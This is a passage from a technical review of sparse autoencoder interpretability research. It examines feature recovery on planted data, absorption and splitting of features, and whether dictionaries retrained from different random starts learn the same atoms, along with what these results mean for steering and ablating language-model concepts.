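The swap does not rule out errors in the encoder, though. With 5,000 features and ten active, ReLU SAEs activated about 120 latents per input, of which about 1% were correct. TopK SAEs activated ten, of which about 3% were correct. Even with 100 features, where the TopK atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, only about half of the active latents were correct.

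TopK is also an exception to the main result. With 100 features, its dictionary was good enough to allow an MCC of about 0.87 on the new combinations. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.35 to 0.45 that the same type of SAE scored in the test of training-set size, which also had 100 features with ten active.

DL-FISTA also failed at 5,000 features, with an average cosine of about 0.25. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. Their experiment may overstate the difficulty, because they kept the training set at 5,000 samples as the number of features grew. With ten features active per sample, each of 5,000 features appears only about ten times. They varied the amount of data only for 100 features, so a shortage of examples could partly explain the failure at larger sizes.

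They also compared the methods on real activations, where nobody can measure recovery. The task was to classify texts from the codes, on eight datasets:

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma 2 2B, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six. The gains over the probe are tiny, and the Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, compared with 40 billion for the largest dictionary of Gao and colleagues. The test texts came from the same distributions as the training texts, since no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. The results show that per-input inference is practical with 16,384 atoms, but they don't show that it handles new combinations in a language model.

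### Accurate reconstruction without recovery

Other planted-feature experiments have found even lower recovery. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs explained 71% of the variance of synthetic activations but recovered only about 9% of the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 planted features. Reconstruction error was close to its minimum, yet only 0.42% of the features matched a dictionary atom with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and the codes had about ten times as many active latents as the data had active features. In one setting, doubling the dictionary to 512 atoms raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, a larger effect than any change to the sparsity penalty.

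In easier settings, SAEs recover every planted feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which introduces a larger benchmark, notes that toy experiments typically have fewer than ten features. Recovery rates therefore depend heavily on the data, and they don't carry over to language models. The reasons a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one apply more generally.

### Absorption

The clearest case arises when one feature implies another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use the word "short", which always starts with S. Let $u_P$ be the direction of the parent feature "starts with S" and $u_C$ the direction of the child feature "short". Assume that they are orthogonal, have length one, and take the value 1 when active. Now consider the dictionaries with atoms

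$$w_1 = u_P, \qquad w_2 = u_C + \delta\,u_P, \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1 .$$

At $\delta = 0$ this is the true dictionary. For any other word starting with S, the code is $(1, 0)$. For "short" it is $(1-\delta,\ 1)$, because

$$(1-\delta)\,u_P + (u_C + \delta\,u_P) = u_P + u_C .$$

Reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so the squared error gives no reason to prefer the truth. The L1 penalty does distinguish these dictionaries. If both features are active with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average sum of the code is

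$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} ,$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$. The parent latent is then silent on "short", and the atom for "short" supplies both features.

Part of this reduction in the penalty comes from making the second atom longer. If the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its atom, as in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the factor $2-\delta$ becomes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their $k$ places for another feature.

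Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the SAE learned the $\delta = 1$ solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. At the frequencies they used ($p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$), absorption lowers the average sum for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

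Absorption can occur even when the child doesn't always imply the parent. Suppose the child occurs alone with probability $p_{01}$. No non-negative code can then rebuild it exactly, and the squared error on those inputs is $\delta^2/(1+\delta^2)$. For small $\delta$ this error grows with $\delta^2$ while the reduction in the sparsity penalty grows with $\delta$, so a little absorption always lowers the loss. The best amount is roughly $\lambda p_{11}/(2p_{01})$, which is negligible for a weak penalty unless the child hardly ever occurs alone. This fits the experiments in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, where imperfect co-occurrence also led to absorption, depending on the strength of the penalty. Forcing each encoder row to equal its atom removed absorption in those toy models. A plausible reason is that a latent with the atom $u_C + u_P$ would then respond to every word starting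 with S.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects words starting with S fairly well (F1 score of 0.81), but it does not activate on "short". A latent specific to that word activates instead. The atom of this second latent has a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent normally is. Zeroing the second latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the probe's direction from its atom, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

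Zeroing the "starts with S" latent therefore doesn't remove that concept from "short", and testing on other words won't reveal this. Zeroing the "short" latent removes the first-letter feature along with the word. Adding the parent atom still works because $w_1$ is the true direction, but adding the child atom increases both features.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases in which one absorbing latent clearly dominates, so it probably underestimates how often absorption happens. But all of these tests looked at features for the first letter of a word, and the rate could be quite different for concepts that people want to steer.

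### Splitting, merging and the wrong number of active latents

A dictionary with more latents than it needs may split one feature across several of them. Suppose that activations with a concept fall into two equally common groups, at $u + \varepsilon v$ and $u - \varepsilon v$, where $v$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $u$. An SAE with one atom along $u$ has a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on these activations. With one atom for each group, the error is zero and only one latent is active at a time. If the spare latent has no better use, splitting the feature lowers the loss.

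In another Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They regard such splits as fairly harmless, since a person can still recognise both halves. But a split can make an edit incomplete. Zeroing the lowercase latent leaves the concept in place on every capitalised word, and adding its atom pushes towards lowercase as well as towards L. An experimenter can zero both latents, but first has to find them. Chanin and colleagues looked for splits by training a classifier on one latent, then on two, and checking whether its F1 score rose by more than 0.03.

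Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with images in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. An SAE encodes each image patch separately, so it may use different latents for neighbouring patches of the same lawn. Adding a training term that favours agreement between neighbouring patches improved the recovery of planted concepts in 288 of 300 settings.

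Dictionaries that are too narrow have the opposite problem. Suppose that 20% of activations contain only the French feature, 5% only the food feature and 5% both, again with orthogonal directions and values of 1. If an SAE has a single latent for the pair and no offset, the atom with the lowest reconstruction error is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix},$$

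whose diagonal gives the frequency of each feature and whose other entries give the frequency of both together. This atom is proportional to $w_A + 0.30\,w_B$. Its cosine with the French direction is 0.96, so a recovery test would count it as a success, yet every unit of French that it adds comes with 0.30 units of food. The difference in means on the same data is $w_A + 0.13\,w_B$. A merged atom can thus be *more* contaminated than the dense direction it is supposed to improve on.

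Setting the number of active latents too low causes mixing even when the dictionary is wide enough. With the same data and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, the true dictionary has to drop a feature whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the food atom to $w_B + 0.62\,w_A$ reduces the error to 0.019, so choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction at this L0 would reject the correct one. Zeroing the tilted food latent on a French recipe would also remove about 72% of the French component.

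Setting the number too high is also harmful, as Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found with a small network that squeezes 32 features into eight dimensions. The network drops the ten least important features and represents the other 22, each of which is present in 5% of inputs, so that about one is active at a time. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on its activations, using three random starts per setting:

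| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered at cosine 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

Between the first and last rows, reconstruction error fell by a factor of 34 while feature recovery collapsed. With 13 latents available for about one feature, an SAE can reconstruct that feature by combining many atoms, none of which has to point in its direction.

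The right L0 for a language model is unknown. In the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, latents from very sparse dictionaries missed many of the words they should have detected, so zeroing them would only partly remove the feature. Latents from denser dictionaries responded to many wrong words, so zeroing them would disturb unrelated text. The cleanest latents came from dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

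### Correct atoms with wrong codes

Finding a feature's direction doesn't guarantee finding the inputs on which it is active, and *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that neither implies the other in general. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE whose atoms can be exactly right while its codes are wrong. The SAE has no biases or L1 penalty, and its encoder rows equal its atoms. Under the paper's assumptions about the geometry, the true directions minimise the SAE's loss. The codes are also correct if the features are so rare that two are almost never active together. Otherwise, features with opposing directions partly cancel.

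In one example, the first of three features has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. When the true values are $(0.5,\ 1.0,\ 0.8)$, the SAE's code is $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0)$. Zeroing the second latent subtracts only 0.2 from a feature with a value of 1.0, and zeroing the third does nothing, although its feature has a value of 0.8. Adding either latent's atom still pushes along a true feature direction.

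The SAE causes only part of this loss. The values $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0)$ produce exactly the same activation, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart. The second example has three directions at 120 degrees, which sum to zero. The true values are $(0.7,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$, and the SAE's code is $(0.3,\ 0,\ 0)$. Subtracting 0.3 from all three true values leaves the activation unchanged and gives $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, the code that an ideal sparse decoder would return. Superposition accounts for the change from the true values to $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, and the SAE accounts only for the remaining difference.

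The theory covers a narrow range of cases because it assumes that no two feature directions overlap positively, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions. Cui and colleagues' own synthetic test had 200 features in 20 dimensions, which cannot satisfy this condition. Prieto and colleagues also found positive overlaps between words that occur together. Still, each latent in the synthetic test responded to fewer true features as the features became rarer, which agrees with the theory.

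Their further theorem, that the true dictionary is the *unique* solution under extreme sparsity, seems to need another condition. If four features point both ways along two axes of a plane, rotating all four atoms by 45 degrees gives another ReLU SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly, because each pair of opposite latents copies one coordinate without error. A plain ReLU loss does not exclude this rotated dictionary, though allowing only one active latent would.

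### Matching latents that stay silent

Bal tested atoms and codes separately. For each of the 22 represented features, Bal picked the atom with the highest absolute cosine to the feature, then presented 500 inputs containing only that feature and recorded whether the atom's latent became active. In a rerun with fixed random seeds, the SAE with four active latents had a match above 0.90 for all 22 features, but two of the matching latents were never active. The SAE with 13 active latents had 18 such matches, and three of those latents were never active. On a different operating system, tiny rounding differences changed the result for this second SAE to 19 matches, with four latents never active.

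Bal's abstract gives a much higher rate of 77% for the degraded SAE, based on 17 silent latents out of 22 in the original run. It describes them as matches above 0.90, but that SAE had very few such matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as exceeding 0.90, at 0.92. The 77% therefore mostly counts features that the SAE had failed to find. The rerun also raises a question about the SAE itself, because the same settings recovered 11% of the features originally and 18 of 22 the second time.

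Each of the two silent latents in the good SAE belonged to a pair of features that the network had placed in opposite directions. In one pair, features 1 and 8 were almost exactly opposite, and one atom matched both because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine. The atom's latent was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, since its values cannot be negative.

Zeroing this latent to remove feature 8 has no effect, but subtracting its atom from the activation raises feature 8 in the network's output by 310 times the average change in the other features. Bal concludes that an experimenter should test a latent separately for each use, because a latent can be useless for detecting a feature even when its atom steers that feature very well.

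The matching procedure may have created part of this problem. A non-negative code can't reconstruct feature 8 from an atom pointing the opposite way, so other atoms must reconstruct it. One of them might have a cosine of 0.99 with feature 8 and be active whenever the feature is present. Bal's procedure would miss that atom if the opposite one had a higher absolute cosine, because it keeps only the atom with the highest. Matching by signed cosine would have avoided these cases.

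Bal also ran the test on a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. True directions were unavailable, so Bal used difference-in-means directions from eight positive and eight negative prompts, and lowered the threshold for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching atom, and one of the seven latents was inactive. For the typical match, zeroing the latent suppressed words for its own concept only about 1.6 times as much as it affected words for the other concepts. With seven cases, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.05 to 5.3.

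## Do retrained dictionaries find the same features?

Researchers can't check a dictionary against a language model's true features, which are unknown, so they train a second dictionary on the same activations and check whether it contains the same atoms. If the data determine the dictionary, two runs from different random starts should agree. Reported agreement ranges from 30% to 97%, mostly because studies measured different things on dictionaries of different sizes. Some real disagreement remains, mainly about TopK SAEs.

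### Matching atoms between two runs

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries starts with matching their atoms. The simplest method pairs each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, the atom with which it has the highest cosine similarity. But two atoms may share a nearest neighbour. If $a_1$ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $a_2$ has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1, both are paired with $b_1$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, which here is $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$.

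Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, average the cosines of the matched pairs. They call the score PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient). For two dictionaries of $n$ atoms it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(a_i,\, b_{\pi(i)}\right)\right| ,$$

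where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The absolute value means that an atom and its opposite count as a match, the same choice that caused trouble in Bal's experiment.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count shared features instead of averaging. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the atoms and once on the encoder rows, and call a feature shared only if both runs match it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this count alongside a looser one, which includes any atom that has a cosine above 0.7 with some atom in the other dictionary.

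The average match score and the share of atoms that score above a threshold can give very different impressions of how well two dictionaries agree. If 80% of atoms match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.2, the average is 0.80 and the share above 0.7 is 80%. If every atom matches at 0.69, the average is 0.69 but the share is zero. Paulo and Belrose tried both nearest-neighbour and one-to-one pairing and found that the choice between them matters much less in practice.

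Unrelated dictionaries also get a positive score, because each atom is matched with the closest of thousands of candidates. The best of $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions has a cosine of roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n / d}$ with a given atom when $d$ is large. For 16,384 atoms in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, this is about 0.16, and a chance match at 0.7 practically never happens. Chance scores are much higher in few dimensions. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions and compared trained atoms with the true directions. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a ReLU SAE 0.63. Sixteen random atoms would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE did hardly better than chance.

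Even this baseline can be too low, because it assumes that directions spread evenly around the origin. Language-model activations often share a large offset from the origin, which makes them point in similar directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped Pythia-160M activations into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres. After they subtracted the mean activation, the average cosine fell to 0.002.

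### Accounting for the range of results

Two further studies measure how often each atom recurs across several training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For each atom in one SAE, they recorded the fraction of the other 95 that contain an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if this fraction is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs per setting and call a feature stable if both other runs contain a match.

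The main results for TopK SAEs are:

| Source | Activations | Latents | What the figure measures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Atom and encoder row both match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Atom and encoder row both match | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Atom matches in an average other run | 75% |
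| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Atom matches in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Atom matches in both other runs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine | 0.80 |
| Song and colleagues | Synthetic | 16 | Average cosine with the true directions | 0.97 |

The 0.97 measures recovery of planted features by a dictionary with exactly the right size and number of active latents, so it isn't comparable to the other figures. The 75% and 52% come from the same dictionaries under different definitions, so the choice of definition alone can change the result by more than 20 points.

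Average matched cosines for Pythia-160M agree quite well across studies. Song and colleagues reported 0.80, Brzozowski and Chung got 0.80 with ordinary TopK SAEs, and Nelson and colleagues got 0.81 with their TopK baseline. Song and colleagues chose the settings of each SAE type for the highest consistency, so their figure is probably on the high side for that setup.

Dictionary size accounts for some of the remaining gap. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents to the Pythia SAEs. They also cite earlier work, including *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), in which more than 90% of latents recurred between runs. That work used smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2.

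Having more latents than features can lower agreement between runs without making the atoms worse. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 planted features, its match with the planted features was 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several atoms can approximate the same feature, and different runs learn different approximations. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match with the planted features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs to 0.60. So a low score between runs may mean that the SAE missed the features or that it learned several versions of them.

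### Why TopK might be less stable than ReLU

Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite. The comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 supports Paulo and Belrose:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
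| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately, but this does not seem to explain their greater stability. The SAEs in the second ReLU row and the first TopK row explain almost the same variance, and the ReLU SAE is still clearly more stable. The same holds for JumpReLU against TopK in the last two rows.

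A small example suggests a reason. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK dictionaries can reconstruct even a single direction perfectly. Let $v$ be the true direction, let $u$ be a direction at right angles to it, and take two atoms at 60 degrees on either side of $v$:

$$d_+ = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u, \qquad d_+ + d_- = v .$$

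An SAE with at least two active latents can reconstruct $v$ from this pair. Another run might use a different perpendicular direction $u'$, and its atoms would have a cosine of only 0.25 with those of the first. As long as a latent is free, TopK does not favor the single atom $v$ over either pair, but an L1 penalty does, because each pair needs weights that sum to 2 instead of 1.

This would explain why L1 helps, and also why TopK SAEs become less stable as $k$, the number of active latents, increases. Real dictionaries have less freedom than the one in the example, since a spare latent can usually reconstruct something else. Lim and colleagues saw the largest effect of $k$. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3.4% at $k=256$. Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so even with an ideal dictionary, sparse codes can be unique only up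 to $k=256$.

Dead latents, which never activate, account for part of that collapse. They made up 69% of the dictionary at $k=256$ and under 2% of the other two. But among the latents that activated often enough to study, only about 16% were stable.

Dead or nearly dead latents may also explain why Song and colleagues got the opposite result for ReLU. Their ReLU SAE had many latents that were rarely active and matched poorly, and these lower the PW-MCC because it averages over the whole dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose suggested that differences in dead latents partly explain the discrepancy. Nobody seems to have tested this by recomputing both sets of results with the same latents excluded.

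### Reconstruction settles before the atoms do

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving within 20 passes through the data, when atoms from different runs were no more alike than random ones. The average cosine similarity between each atom and its closest match in another run rose for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes similar cases, in which atom similarity was within 1.5% of the random baseline when reconstruction already looked finished.

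One would expect this if many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well. Training quickly finds one of them, and only afterward do the small remaining differences in loss move the atoms toward a common solution. An experimenter who stops training when the reconstruction curve flattens may stop long before the atoms reach that solution.

The amount of training also affects comparisons between dictionary sizes. On Pythia-410M, Liu found that dictionaries of quite different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline with enough training, and an apparent limit on the size of stable dictionaries disappeared. Some of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in larger SAEs may therefore come from stopping training too early, although they used a much stricter measure.

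Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner for atom and encoder row | BatchTopK: shared at 0.7 | ReLU: shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
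| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. The weaker matches can pair latents that represent different features. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the smaller run's latent responded to medical words and its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

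Even these figures may overstate how well dictionaries from independent runs match. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). If the runs had started from independent random weights, the chance of a matching index would be less than one in 16,000 per pair. The runs therefore probably started from the same random weights, which would help the atoms to match.

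More training doesn't seem to eliminate instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable features fell early, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Apparent gains in stability can also be temporary. Liu found that resetting dead latents made the average best cosine jump to 0.89 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resets.

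### What separates stable features from unstable ones

Most features in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). To find out how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues set latents to zero and passed the altered reconstruction to the rest of the model. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%) and tend to have smaller values. Removing the stable latents still harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more.

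Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable latents were more often about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 identified a latent's group from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

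A latent can have a clear description without being stable. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored well, but its nearest match in the other training run had a similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions could still score well there, but almost no features were stable, so stability distinguished the trained model from the untrained one when description scores didn't.

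Common features are more likely to reappear in a retrained dictionary. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average matched cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. But frequency is a fairly weak predictor of whether an individual latent is stable. Lim and colleagues measured how well statistics from a single run predict stability, using the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one (guessing gives 0.5). Frequency alone scored 0.61, while a classifier using six statistics scored 0.87.

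The best single predictor of whether an atom would return was neighbour crowding, its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 0.82. Atoms in crowded regions were *more* likely to return. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, since every run should find an isolated direction but different runs could find different directions in a crowded region. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best candidates. This is evidence against the possibility that crowding produced false matches because some atom is always nearby.

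The classifier can flag a latent without the need to train a second SAE. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M (0.82), and somewhat less well on GPT-2 after rescaling the statistics (0.77). The dictionaries it is fitted on and those it is applied to need roughly comparable amounts of training. When fitted on dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens and applied to ones trained on a billion, it scored at most 0.70.

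### Many bases for one subspace

An unstable atom can still reflect real structure in the activations. Suppose a layer encodes the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight at 0 degrees and noon at 180, and an SAE represents it with three atoms 120 degrees apart. Every time of day lies between two neighbouring atoms, so two positive weights reconstruct it exactly. One run might place its atoms at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. If all times of day are equally common, the two dictionaries have the same error, L0 and L1 penalty.

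The nearest atoms of the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. The first run has a latent that is active from midnight to 4 p.m., and the second has one that is active from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. Neither is a more correct unit than the other. The runs share the plane, but the choice of axes within it is arbitrary, which is called basis ambiguity.

Some concepts do appear to have this kind of geometry. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found a group of GPT-2 latents that traces out a cycle for the days of the week. The months formed a circle in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid SAE bases.

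To see whether the mechanism produces instability, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but atoms for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, because a plane is so small a space that two sets of atoms would often match at 0.7 by chance. In the three-atom example, a random rotation would leave the atoms close enough to match about three times in four. Many of the learned atoms probably pointed partly out of the plane, like $d_+$ and $d_-$ above.

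The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The main directions among one run's unstable atoms accounted for another run's unstable atoms nearly as well as for the first run's own. This suggests a shared region that each run divides up differently. But the region is large: measured by effective rank, the unstable atoms spread over 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. There are only about a fifth as many unstable atoms as stable ones, and a smaller set would tend to have a lower effective rank regardless.

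The results fit basis ambiguity, but they don't show that unstable latents are mostly pieces of circles or other simple shapes. That seems unlikely, because these latents typically represent things like word fragments and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

### A shared start is not agreement

Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs to address instability between training runs. Each atom must be a weighted average of a fixed set of points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations, though some versions allow a small deviation. Different runs produced much more similar dictionaries than ordinary SAEs did. But every run initialized its atoms at the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

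Brzozowski and Chung separated the constraint from the starting point. They measured the average cosine distance between matched atoms of two runs (one minus the cosine):

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 images | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, same shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

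When runs started from the same dictionary, ordinary TopK SAEs agreed more closely than archetypal SAEs on both models, so the archetypal constraint wasn't necessary for the agreement. When archetypal runs started from different random dictionaries, the distance between them fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The constraint slowed convergence in this test, which covered one layer of one language model and one set of training settings.

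Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, the data are making the runs converge. If it starts at zero and stays there, the comparison hasn't tested whether they do. The same caution applies to comparing published dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed.

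In the main experiments of Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, the runs had different random starts but saw the same data in the same order. Agreement would probably be lower if the runs also used a different order or a fresh sample of text.

### Ordering and pooling

Wang and colleagues tried to make dictionaries more consistent by ordering the latents. Their training loss measures how well the first $\ell$ latents alone reconstruct the activation, for varying $\ell$, so the early latents have to capture what is most useful. On synthetic data with 100 planted features, the average match with the true atoms rose from 0.48 for an ordinary SAE to 0.81, and the match between runs rose from 0.57 to 0.66.

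On Gemma 2 2B, the leading latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and stability across all 4,096 was lower. The theorem behind the method gives no reason to expect better matching. It shows that ordering the latents prevents them from being shuffled, but the Hungarian algorithm already matches latents regardless of their order.

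Another approach is to train several SAEs and keep the atoms that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. Starting from the least repeatable atoms gave much worse reconstruction.

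Pooling seems the more promising of the two, but it requires training every SAE in the pool. A stricter test would compare two such dictionaries built from separate pools, since two built from one pool would again share a starting point. Some atoms also drifted toward less repeatable directions during the further training, so those directions must help somewhat with reconstruction.

### What instability means for an edit

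A latent that doesn't reappear when the dictionary is retrained can still work well for steering the model, but its label and the tests of its side effects don't carry over to the new dictionary.

Even if a latent has a match in the next run with a cosine similarity of 0.7, the two may not give the same edit. If the first latent's atom is exactly the French direction, steering with its match moves activations about as far in an orthogonal direction as toward French.

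Zeroing is more fragile still, since two runs can have similar atoms and activate different latents, as the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues often did. The pair $d_+$ and $d_-$ shows how badly it can go. Zeroing $d_+$ when the activation is $v$ leaves

$$d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u ,$$

which removes only half the concept and adds a larger push in an unrelated direction. A run that had learned $v$ as a single atom would have removed it cleanly.

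For a concept that occupies a plane, an experimenter can avoid the arbitrary axes by removing the activation's whole component in the plane, which gives the same result in every run. Moving the concept to a chosen value is harder, and no single atom, however stable, solves the problem. On the time-of-day circle, for example, adding a unit vector toward noon to an activation at midnight gives zero, which doesn't represent any time.

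Latents used for steering are probably more stable than the 30% figure suggests, because people usually want to steer with fairly common concepts, and unstable latents are more often about spelling and punctuation. But none of these studies measured stability specifically for latents chosen for steering.

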